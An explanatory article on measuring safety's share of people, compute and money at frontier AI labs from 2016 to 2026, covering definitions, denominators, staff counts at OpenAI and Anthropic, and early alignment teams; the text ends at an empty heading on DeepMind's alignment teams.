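# How safety's share of AI lab resources changed, 2016 to 2026

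## What it means for safety's share to rise or fall

The safety share of an artificial intelligence (AI) lab is the percentage of its resources that goes to safety work. Safety work is meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, whether they behave in ways their developers did not intend or people misuse them. The resources are people, money and compute, the computing power that a lab needs to train, study and run its models. Between 2016 and 2026 the companies that build the most capable systems grew from research groups of dozens into businesses with thousands of staff, and the safety share is one way to judge whether safety work kept pace. No lab has published consistent figures for its share over time, so outsiders have to assemble them from staff lists, press reports, pledges and occasional disclosures, which often count different things.

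### The companies and the dividing date

A frontier lab is a company or company division that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Six developers matter most for the decade.

- OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab and now makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind is Google's main AI lab, which took its present form in April 2023 when Google merged DeepMind, a part of the company since 2014, with another of its AI groups, Google Brain.
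- Anthropic makes the Claude models; senior researchers who left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety founded the company between December 2020 and February 2021, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models inside a much larger social media business.
- Microsoft, the software company, is a major investor in OpenAI and also develops models of its own.
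- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, founded in 2023, and half of its founding members had left by February 2026, as Tech Brew (2026) reported.

Researchers differ on which labs to include. The research group Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources, a list that leaves out Microsoft. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, though they noted that Meta and Microsoft would qualify on some criteria.

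OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed both the labs' total resources and the amount they spent on safety. Before then, the labs mostly employed researchers and engineers, and few members of the public used their models directly. Afterwards, they hired salespeople, lawyers and support staff, which increased the total. They also gained many users, some of whom wanted help with fraud or more serious harm, and this created safety jobs that had barely existed in a research lab.

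### How a team can grow while its share falls

The calculation itself is a single division:

safety share = safety resources ÷ total resources × 100

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, 10 of whom work on safety. Some years later it has 2,000 staff, 100 of whom work on safety. The safety team has grown tenfold, but its share of staff has fallen from 10% to 5% because the lab's total staff grew twentyfold. The team's break-even growth, meaning the growth it needed to keep its 10% share, was also twentyfold, to 200 people. The lab could truthfully announce that its safety team had grown by 900%, even though safety's share had halved.

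Safety's compute can grow even when its share stays constant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab might divide its chips, assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months. Under that assumption, a constant 5% share gives safety twice as much compute after six months, even if no one's priorities change.

People disagree about whether safety's share of a lab's resources or the absolute amount of safety work matters more, and the answer depends on how safety research works. If a finding about how models deceive their users stays true whatever the size of the company, a hundred researchers will discover more than ten did, and the amount matters more. If each new model brings new problems, and a lab with more capability researchers produces such models faster, safety work has to keep up with the rest of the lab, and the share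 is the better guide. Gan's model includes elements of both views. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers all later danger, but the speed at which it accumulates depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. That dependence is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and a reader who rejects it has reason to give more weight to absolute growth. The share measures only whether safety kept its place within the lab.

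### Three shares, not one

Safety's shares of a lab's people, compute and money need separate calculations, because a lab can give safety a large share of one and a small share of another. For example, a hypothetical lab might spend 30% of its budget on staff and 70% on compute, and give safety 10% of its staff, at average pay, and 2% of its compute. Safety's share of the money would then be 4.4%, with 3 percentage points from salaries and 1.4 from compute.

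Safety's share of staff is easy to confuse with its share of spending. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a "rough estimate" of how AI companies are staffed. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) concluded from that estimate that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money that goes into making systems more powerful. That may well be right, but a headcount alone cannot establish it. At a lab where compute takes up most of the budget, safety's share of the money could be far lower than its share of staff, or higher if the safety teams run large experiments.

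Outsiders can attempt headcounts using staff profiles and the names on papers. Compute is harder to see from outside but may prove easier to audit. In September 2026 Anthropic described it as among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Money is the hardest to measure, because companies' published accounts seldom separate safety from other research. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab could meet that target while spending a much smaller fraction of all its money on safety, because the target covers only research budgets.

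### Who counts as safety staff

Most of the disagreement about headcounts comes from the numerator, the number of people counted as safety staff. Narrow safety staff are people whose main job is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They work on alignment (making systems pursue what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or testing models for dangerous capabilities. Broad safety staff also include people who work on misuse, content policy, security and user protection.

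An interpretability researcher who studies how a model represents deception belongs to both the narrow group and the broad one. An analyst who finds and bans accounts that use a chatbot to write scam emails belongs only to the broad group. This work protects people, but banks and online marketplaces employ similar analysts, and a lab would need them even if its models never became more capable.

The third job belongs to an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. This could count as broad safety work, because refusal is a defence against misuse. It could also count as narrow, because the training methods come largely from alignment research and the harm is severe if the requests concern biological weapons. It is sensible to count this engineer as broad safety staff, and as narrow only where there is evidence that preventing severe harm is the main part of the job. Many such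 engineers do embedded safety work in teams that prepare models for release and are not called safety teams, so a count based on team names will miss their work.

The problem in the engineer's case is a general one. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clear boundary" between safety research and capabilities research. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a model more helpful, and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that the three companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was work on improving human feedback. Counting that category as product development would leave 49 safety papers, a drop of 39%.

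In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish how they divide their compute. Their scheme counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. They chose a strict rule because they want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and a looser one would let a lab continue capabilities research under a safety label. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give. The strict rule probably undercounts how much a lab does for safety, though, because it excludes work that serves both purposes.

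Their proposal includes a hypothetical disclosure in which research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4% of a lab's compute, and classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse take another 4%. If the first figure stands for narrow safety work, safety's share of compute is 4%. Under a broad definition that also counts the classifiers, it is 8%.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator matters as much. Total staff includes everyone a lab employs, including sales, legal and operations, while research staff includes only those who research, train and test models. Total staff is usually easier to find, and it reflects what kind of company the lab has become. But opening a sales office lowers the safety share without in itself making models more dangerous. Dividing by research staff removes that effect and comes closer to the comparison many people have in mind, between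 those who make models more capable and those who make them safe. Research staff are hard to count, though, because several labs give the title "member of technical staff" to both researchers and product engineers.

When a lab is a division of a large company, the only useful base for calculating safety's share is the AI division. Most people at Meta and Microsoft do work unrelated to frontier models, so safety's share of the entire workforce would be close to zero and not very informative. The AI division's boundaries, however, change whenever the company reorganises.

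Adding a few details to the invented lab shows how much these choices affect safety's share. Suppose its research staff, which included all its narrow safety staff, grew from 80 at the start to 800 later. Suppose too that its staff working on misuse and user protection grew from 2 at the start to 200 after its chatbot became popular.

| Invented lab | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 100 | 2,000 |
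| Research staff | 80 | 800 |
| Narrow safety staff | 10 | 100 |
| Broad safety staff | 12 | 300 |
| Narrow safety staff as a share of total staff | 10% | 5% |
| Narrow safety staff as a share of research staff | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Broad safety staff as a share of total staff | 12% | 15% |

Safety's share halved, stayed level or rose by a quarter, and nobody has miscounted. (Dividing broad safety staff by research staff would not give a true share, because most of the fraud analysts are not in the research total to begin with.)

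Safety's share of compute also depends on which total is used. Gan's hypothetical reference case gives 50% of a lab's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so safety has 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute. The first real figure from a lab can be misread in the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes the company's compute allocation as one of three measures. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes this measure as safety research's share of total compute, but the figure it reports, 6% for one week in July 2026, is a share of the compute used for AI research and development. Under Gan's split, 6% of research compute would be only about 3.3% of the total.

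### Comparing two dates

Safety's share at any two dates in the decade can be compared only if the same things were counted at both. In the invented lab, comparing the narrow count of safety staff at the start (10% of the total) with the broad count later (15%) would suggest that safety's share had grown by half. With the same definition at both dates, the share either halved or rose by a quarter, depending on the definition.

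This mistake is easy to make with real sources, partly because the meaning of "safety" has changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted published safety papers by subject and found that interpretability and related efforts to understand models fell from 55.9% of them in 2020 to 32.5in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Some years had few papers, which makes their shares unstable, and paper counts do not measure staff numbers, but the shift is large. Anyone who used interpretability researchers as a proxy for all safety researchers over this period would have seen safety's share of the field appear to fall by about two fifths, even if it had not changed.

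Mergers also make the safety share hard to compare over time. In April 2023, DeepMind merged with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. A fall in the share across that month could mean only that Brain brought in many researchers and few safety specialists. The comparison should either include Brain's staff in the earlier count or start after the merger.

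## How many people the labs employed, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI grew from 52 employees in 2016 to about 4,500 in March 2026, an increase of about 87-fold. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or about 62-fold. To keep its share of staff, a safety team had to grow by the same factor as its company. A team that grew tenfold in either period would have lost more than four fifths of its share.

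| Company | Date | Total staff | Growth since previous figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | – | Tax filing, everyone employed during the year |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | 7.2-fold | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | 2.1-fold | Press reports |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | More than 3,000 | 3.9-fold | Press reports |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | 1.5-fold | Press reports |
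| OpenAI | End of 2026 | 8,000 | 1.8-fold | Reported plan, not a count |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | – | Press reports |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | 3.5-fold | Press reports |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | 3.1-fold | Share prospectus |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | 5.6-fold | Share prospectus |

### OpenAI

The 2016 figure of 52 comes from the tax return that OpenAI filed as a non-profit. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI companies' staff and finances, quotes the entry as "Total number of individuals employed in calendar year 2016". That total includes people who left during the year, so OpenAI may have had fewer than 52 staff at the end of it. This hardly affects the growth rate, but it matters more for safety's share in 2016, because with so few staff, one safety researcher more or less changes the share by about two percentage points.

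Over the next six years OpenAI grew by about 38% a year, reaching 375 people in February 2023. That was close to its size when it released ChatGPT, less than three months earlier. It then grew much faster. Staff doubled by late 2023 and rose twelvefold over the three years to March 2026, more than doubling each year on average. More than nine in ten of the people OpenAI added over the decade arrived after February 2023.

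OpenAI's two most recent counts are harder to reconcile. Growing from 3,000 to 4,500 employees in four months would mean adding about 375 people a month, as many as the whole company employed in early 2023. OpenAI may have hired that fast, but "more than 3,000" is only a minimum, and the figure may have been some months old when it was published. The nearly sixfold rise from late 2023 to March 2026 is a safer measure of growth than the change over those four months.

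OpenAI's plan to have 8,000 staff by the end of 2026 would need hiring at a similar rate, about 390 people a month from March. Companies miss or change such targets, so the 8,000 figure should not be used to calculate safety's share until OpenAI has that many staff. Using it in March would have made the share look 44% lower than it was.

### Anthropic

Anthropic employed roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. These figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The latest count rests on stronger evidence than any of OpenAI's recent ones, because a company must file a prospectus before selling shares to the American public and can face legal claims if it misstates important facts there.

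Anthropic's own researchers used internal data to study how AI had changed the company's workforce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). They found that the company had tripled in size in a year, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length. Dividing 5,300 by three gives about 1,770 people in the autumn of 2025. Steady growth between the two dates in the prospectus would give about 1,970. The estimates are close enough to support each other, and the gap suggests that hiring sped up in the final year.

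Before the prospectus became public, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) put Anthropic at roughly 5,000 people around 1 June 2026, when the company announced it had filed a confidential draft. Steady growth would have produced about 3,800 by then. If 5,000 was right, Anthropic grew very quickly in the first half of the year and then added only 6% in four months. More likely, the figure was rounded up or included people whom the prospectus leaves out.

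Anthropic's count of 5,300 is higher than OpenAI's 4,500, but the OpenAI count is six months older. If OpenAI grew steadily from 4,500 to 8,000, it would have had nearly 7,000 staff by the end of September, so Anthropic may not have overtaken it.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's headcount isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because those two labs employ their own salespeople, while Google's existing sales force sells Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that Google DeepMind's job advertisements reveal little about sales for this reason. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had 100 safety researchers and 1,000 research staff, safety's share of total staff would probably look higher at Google DeepMind, because its salespeople are on another part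 of Google's payroll.

Staff counts for dates before the 2023 merger should include Google Brain as well as DeepMind, because leaving Brain out inflates safety's break-even growth. If, hypothetically, DeepMind and Brain had each employed 1,000 people and the merged lab later employed 3,000, the break-even growth would be 1.5-fold. Counting only DeepMind at the start would make it threefold.

Data labelling makes xAI's headcount hard to compare with other labs'. Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 openings at xAI for human data roles, which involve labelling and correcting the examples that models learn from. The other labs also use human labelling at scale, but they tend to outsource it or advertise it less openly. A worker who labels data at xAI may count as staff, while someone doing the same job for OpenAI may work for a contractor. Labelling data in-house lowers safety's share of staff without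 changing how the lab treats safety.

### Why the sources disagree

In 2025, market-research firms estimated OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, while press reports gave much lower figures. The difference could change conclusions about safety's share of staff, since a safety team of 100 would be 3.3% of a company of 3,000 but only 1.4% of a company of 7,400.

The higher figure of 7,400 people in 2025 is hard to reconcile with later evidence. OpenAI would have had to lose two fifths of its staff to reach 4,500 by March 2026, while it was advertising hundreds of jobs. Press reports also described its plan to reach 8,000 as nearly doubling the workforce, but that would have been only a modest increase on 7,400. Market-research firms often base their estimates on online professional profiles, which can include contractors and people who have left without updating their page. This probably explains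 the 7,400 figure, but it hasn't been proven.

Counts also disagree for a more ordinary reason: some are out of date. Epoch AI warns that companies' staff counts come out sporadically, and that a newly published count may be months old. If a company's staff triples every year, a three-month-old count is about a quarter too low. Dividing a current number of safety staff by that old total overstates safety's share by almost a third.

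Some figures that look current are extrapolations. To estimate revenue per employee, Epoch assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. This is reasonable for a rough ratio, but the estimate can be far off when one of the earlier counts was out of date. At its apparent pace from November 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI would have had almost 8,300 staff by September, more than it planned to have by the end of the year.

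Epoch's database is still the best starting point for comparing staff counts. It has 51 staff records and stores the date each number refers to separately from the publication date, along with a confidence rating and notes on the evidence. However, only five records have a second source. Sixteen name a particular division, so a careless reader could mistake part of a company for the whole.

The most defensible series uses a company's own filings where they exist and dated press reports where they do not, and leaves out market-research estimates. Filings are stronger evidence because they state a date and have legal weight, but the press reports for OpenAI form a plausible sequence from 375 to 4,500, in which 7,400 would not fit. The series has long gaps, with no figures for OpenAI between 2016 and 2023 or between late 2023 and late 2025. A safety count from mid-2024 therefore has no matching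 total, and the total should be estimated as a range. For OpenAI, that range is 770 to about 3,000, though the true figure was probably in the lower half.

### What kind of staff the labs added

In Anthropic's internal study, the clearest evidence on who joined, technical staff fell from 61% of the company to 56%, although their number kept rising. According to the study, as quoted by Token Runner, "intensive hiring in sales, finance, and recruiting has outpaced" technical hiring. If the 61% applies to the workforce of about 1,770 in autumn 2025, technical staff grew 2.7-fold, from around 1,080 to 2,970, while everyone else grew 3.4-fold, from about 690 to 2,330.

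According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), Anthropic said the shift happened because business departments naturally expand as a company grows and because coding tools now let people without technical training build software. The company also hired fewer junior people, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. About a third of machine-learning team managers said in an internal survey in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI.

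Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of how much work a lab can do. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Their estimate covers only sessions that an employee was directing, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for staff. Safety's share of headcount still approximates its share of the work if safety researchers use agents as heavily as their colleagues do, but overstates it if they use agents less.

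Job advertisements are the best public evidence of OpenAI's mix of staff. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for Epoch AI, collected the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 and sorted them by type of work. They also compared sales-related positions at OpenAI and Anthropic with those of a year earlier.

| Share of open positions | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
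|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales-related | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales-related) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. People who help customers put the products to use accounted for 6 of the 14 percentage points that sales gained at Anthropic, and for 6 of the 10 at OpenAI. Almost half of the sales jobs were outside the United States.

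Many of the other openings were also far from research. OpenAI had 21 for its chip design effort, which made up 3% of its list. The full list must therefore have had about 700 openings, and research, at 7%, would have accounted for around 50. OpenAI was advertising almost as many jobs (43) for chips, a consumer device and robotics, though some of those may also count as research. Anthropic, which does not design chips, was looking for engineers to oversee data centre construction and three lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts.

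Denain and Hutcheson point out that job openings don't measure staff numbers. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires, one or none. Companies also tend to replace salespeople and researchers at different rates, and hard-to-fill vacancies stay listed longer. The study is therefore good evidence that both companies were putting more of their recruitment into sales, but only weak evidence of the share of their employees who worked in sales. It also can't show whether research's share had fallen, because the research figures cover only March 2026.

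The categories are also uncertain. Someone who helps a customer install an AI system may have the title "forward deployed engineer" or "solutions architect", and a count based on titles could easily put that person among technical staff. Moving all the adoption jobs out of sales would reduce sales' share from 31% to 20% at Anthropic, and from 28% to 11% at OpenAI. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, put sales higher, near 40% at both labs. Its separate count covered 708 openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and relied on an AI coding tool to analyse the advertisements. In both counts, sales hiring was far larger than research hiring, but the exact percentages depend on who sorts the jobs.

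Epoch has since begun archiving both companies' job advertisements every day. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists the archive as updated on 25 November 2026. The archive should show how long each position stays open, making it possible to distinguish a surge in hiring from a backlog of unfilled jobs. It will not show how many people were hired through each advertisement.

### How this growth affects safety's share

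If all the safety staff in question are also research staff, a simple formula links safety's share of total staff to its share of research staff:

safety staff ÷ total staff = (safety staff ÷ research staff) × (research staff ÷ total staff)

The last term falls when a company adds salespeople, lawyers and recruiters faster than researchers, and safety's share of total staff falls in proportion.

Anthropic's figures show how large this effect was there, if technical staff stand in for research staff. If safety researchers had been 10% of technical staff throughout, their share of the whole company would have slipped from 6.1% to 5.6%, a relative fall of only 8%. If safety's share of all Anthropic staff turned out to have halved over the same period, business hiring would explain only a minor part of the fall, and safety's share of technical staff would have fallen by about 45%. But technical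 staff also includes engineers who build products. Researchers may have become a smaller part of that group, in which case the effect would be greater than 8%.

The effect could be much stronger at OpenAI. Suppose that 1,000 of its 4,500 staff in March 2026 were researchers, that 100 of those researchers worked on safety, and that the company filled its next 3,500 jobs in the same proportions as its advertisements. It would gain 245 researchers and 980 people in sales-related jobs. The safety team would need about 125 people to remain 10% of research staff, but 178 to keep its 2.2% share of the whole company. If it grew to 125, its share of total staff would fall to 1.6%.

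The staff numbers in that example are invented, and advertisements are a poor guide to actual hires. But the example shows why one safety team can have two very different break-even growth rates, 25% measured against research staff and 78% measured against all staff.

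## How many people worked on safety before ChatGPT

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, roughly a tenth of its staff. DeepMind's two alignment teams had the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time people that year. Both figures are narrow counts from employees who described their own labs in online posts and comments. Anthropic is harder to count because many of the people who left OpenAI to start it cared about safety but had held other jobs there.

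| Lab | Date | Safety staff | Who was counted | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2020 | 7 | Main alignment team, without interpretability | About 190 (estimate) | 3.7% |
| OpenAI | August 2022 | About 30 | All alignment researchers | About 290 | 10% |
| DeepMind | Second half of 2022 | 20–25 | Two alignment teams, in full-time equivalents | – | – |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | About 7 | Scalable alignment team only | About 400 | 1.8% |

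The total of 190 for 2020 is based on OpenAI growing steadily from 52 people in 2016 to 375 in February 2023. The same assumption gives about 320 people for August 2022, close to the 290 that an employee's description implies, so it seems good enough for estimating a rough share.

### The first safety staff and the 2017 grant

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were two of OpenAI's early safety researchers. Amodei led the safety team before he was promoted to vice-president of research, and Christiano led the team that became the main alignment group. Both were at OpenAI by March 2017, when the funder Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed its ties to them. They would make up 3.8% of the 52 people in Epoch AI's record for 2016. That share is a minimum because it leaves out their safety colleagues, and it is rough because the total comes from the previous year. Counting three more people would raise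 it to 9.6%, so an estimate for these years depends heavily on a few individuals.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI provided $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, not only safety. Open Philanthropy's aim was to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support in return for a close partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other board member.

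Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research. The terms, as Open Philanthropy described them, set no minimum number of safety staff and reserved none of the money for safety. The funder acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. Counting the grant's $10 million a year as part of OpenAI's safety budget would therefore be a mistake. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and the funder said it based its case for the grant on that influence.

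Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years to see whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in what OpenAI did. These reviews were not meant to measure staffing levels. Open Philanthropy probably knew more about OpenAI's safety researchers than any other outsider did, but it was not an independent judge of them. Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

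### Learning from human feedback

Much of the early alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind was on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jan Leike, who later led alignment at OpenAI, prototyped it while at DeepMind, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS's *Jan Leike*). At OpenAI, Christiano's group used this method to train models to summarise text. OpenAI called this group the Reflection team and later renamed it the Alignment team.

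OpenAI's Reflection team had seven members at the end of 2020, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* by the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton (2022). Hilton took the names from the team's paper on summarising. Seven people would have been 3.7% of about 190 staff, but this leaves out the interpretability researchers, who worked in a separate team under Chris Olah. If that team had five people, a number chosen only for illustration, OpenAI's narrow share would have been 6.3%.

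OpenAI's researchers then applied human feedback to more useful tasks. They trained models to summarise whole books, to answer questions by searching the web (WebGPT) and to follow users' instructions (InstructGPT). Human feedback later helped make ChatGPT a usable product. OpenAI's safety share for 2022 changes by a factor of three depending on whether work on human feedback counts as safety research.

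### The departures that founded Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei was leaving. Readers in the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* quoted a report that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products. Christiano left in early 2021 to work elsewhere, not on Amodei's project. Leike joined OpenAI around the same time to lead its alignment team.

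Observers disagree about how much of its safety staff OpenAI lost. Hilton called it a misconception that most of the lab's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the Reflection team, four still worked at OpenAI in August 2022 and none worked at Anthropic. Critics accepted this but thought it misleading. They said that many engineers and managers had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, and that a large part of that group left with Amodei. Hilton added a note to the post saying that the figures for one team gave an incomplete picture, and later regretted raising the subject.

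Both accounts can be true, because Hilton was counting jobs and the critics were counting motives. One observer used professional profiles to compile a list, admittedly incomplete, of people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. It has 13 names, including one consultant. Sorting them by what they had done at OpenAI gives very different results depending on where the line falls:

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of the 13 |
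|---|---|---|
| Olah (interpretability) and Tom Henighan (safety team) | 2 | 15% |
| Also Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had led or overseen safety teams | 4 | 31% |
| Also three members of the policy team | 7 | 54% |
| Everyone, on the assumption that all of them left over safety | 13 | 100% |

The lowest figure fits the definition of narrow safety staff best because it is based on people's main jobs, but these were their jobs before Anthropic. Tom Brown, for example, had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, and an engineer with that background could have worked on safety, capabilities or both at Anthropic. None of these accounts gives the share of Anthropic's early staff who worked on safety. The 13 names are also a poor guide to the company's later staff, because even if all 13 had stayed, they would have been only 15% of its 85 employees at the start of 2023.

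The departures also reduced safety work among those who stayed at OpenAI. Several members of Olah's team remained, but most of them stopped working on interpretability, so OpenAI lost more interpretability researchers than moved to Anthropic.

This example, which uses invented numbers of safety staff, shows how these changes affect each lab's share and the total for both. Suppose OpenAI had 190 staff, 20 of whom worked on safety, and 12 people then left to start a new company.

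| Stage | OpenAI | New company | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 20 of 190 (10.5%) | – | 20 of 190 (10.5%) |
| 12 people leave, 6 of them safety staff | 14 of 178 (7.9%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 190 (10.5%) |
| OpenAI moves 3 of its remaining safety staff to other work | 11 of 178 (6.2%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 17 of 190 (8.9%) |
| The new company moves 4 of its engineers into safety | 11 of 178 (6.2%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 21 of 190 (11.1%) |

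The split lowers OpenAI's safety share and creates a company with a very high one, but it adds nobody to the field. The combined share changes only later, when people switch between safety and other work. Counting Anthropic's first safety researchers as a gain in 2021, without subtracting OpenAI's loss, would show growth that didn't happen. Averaging the two labs' percentages after the split would be even more misleading, because it gives a company of 12 the same weight as one of 178. The result is 29%, almost three times the true combined share.

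### OpenAI's alignment staff in August 2022

OpenAI rebuilt its alignment staff within two years. Hilton estimated in August 2022 that it had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, which put alignment at 21% of research staff. Hilton also wrote that researchers were around half of the organisation, which implies a total of about 290 people and an alignment share of about 10% (9% to 11% if "around half" means 45% to 55%).

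At most four of the 30 could have come from the old Reflection team, so at least 26 had joined OpenAI or moved into alignment since the end of 2020. The count rose more than fourfold, from seven people to 30, while the company grew about 1.5-fold. Safety staff probably grew less than this count did, because the seven were one team, while the 30 included everyone working on either practical alignment, which aims to improve the models a lab already offers, or scalable alignment, which concerns future models too capable for people to supervise directly.

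Hilton's figures are approximate, and there are reasons to be cautious about the whole post. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. In March 2026, Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. But Hilton did not single out the staff figures in that warning, and was in a good position to know them.

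A critic who replied to the post when it appeared raised a more serious challenge, guessing that OpenAI had the equivalent of only about ten full-time safety researchers, perhaps slightly fewer, because most of the work on InstructGPT and WebGPT seemed to be capabilities research. Ten people would be 7% of research staff and 3.4% of all staff. Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project, replied that its purpose was to explore how people could supervise more capable models and make them truthful. The critic was somewhat surprised by this but still thought the project harmful because it trained a model to act on the internet.

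Hilton and the critic disagreed partly about whether to classify a project as safety work by its purpose or by its effect. Hilton's figure of 30 is the better one if the test is purpose, since several of the researchers explained their aims and the critic knew the teams only from outside. It is too high if the test is effect, because human feedback made OpenAI's models much easier to sell. A range of 10 to 30 people, or 3% to 10% of staff, covers both views.

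These figures count only research staff. OpenAI also had teams for security, applied safety, and trust and safety, which Hilton mentioned without giving their sizes. Its broad safety share in 2022 was therefore higher than its narrow share by an unknown amount. Part-time work adds a smaller uncertainty. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun spending half his time on safety, so he could be counted as zero, half or one person.

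### Aschenbrenner's count of seven

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave a much lower figure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The essay, published on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people in a company of about 400, or about 1.8% of staff.

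The total is credible, because press reports put OpenAI at 375 people in February. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave no source for his figure of seven, so it is harder to check, but it is plausible for one specialised team. He left out the people working on practical alignment, whom Hilton had included, so the difference between his seven and Hilton's 30 does not show that OpenAI had lost three quarters of its alignment staff in seven months. The Reflection team also had seven members in 2020, but this is a coincidence, since three of them had left the company by August 2022.

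OpenAI's overall alignment share may still have fallen in those months. If it still had 30 alignment researchers in March 2023, they made up 7.5% of 400 staff, down from 10%. It would have needed about 40 to keep the share at 10%.

The two accounts also give different ratios: Hilton's figures imply about three capabilities researchers at OpenAI for every alignment researcher, while Aschenbrenner's imply 57 employees for every member of the scalable alignment team. Neither ratio is wrong, but Aschenbrenner's compares a narrowly defined group with the whole company, including people who did no research. That suits his essay's argument that very few people were working on the hardest part of the problem, but it is less useful as a measure of how much of OpenAI worked on safety.

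Aschenbrenner attributed the small size of OpenAI's alignment team to a shortage of good alignment researchers, and said the company would have liked to hire more. Hilton also thought OpenAI would welcome talented people who wanted to lead new alignment work. A shortage of specialists could limit a team's growth for a year or two, but it is a less convincing explanation for a lab that already employed about 100 capabilities researchers. Aschenbrenner himself argued that alignment was a machine-learning problem that excellent researchers from the wider field could help solve. Moving ten capabilities researchers to alignment would have raised its share of OpenAI's 2022 research staff from 21% to 28% without any hiring.

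### DeepMind's alignment teams

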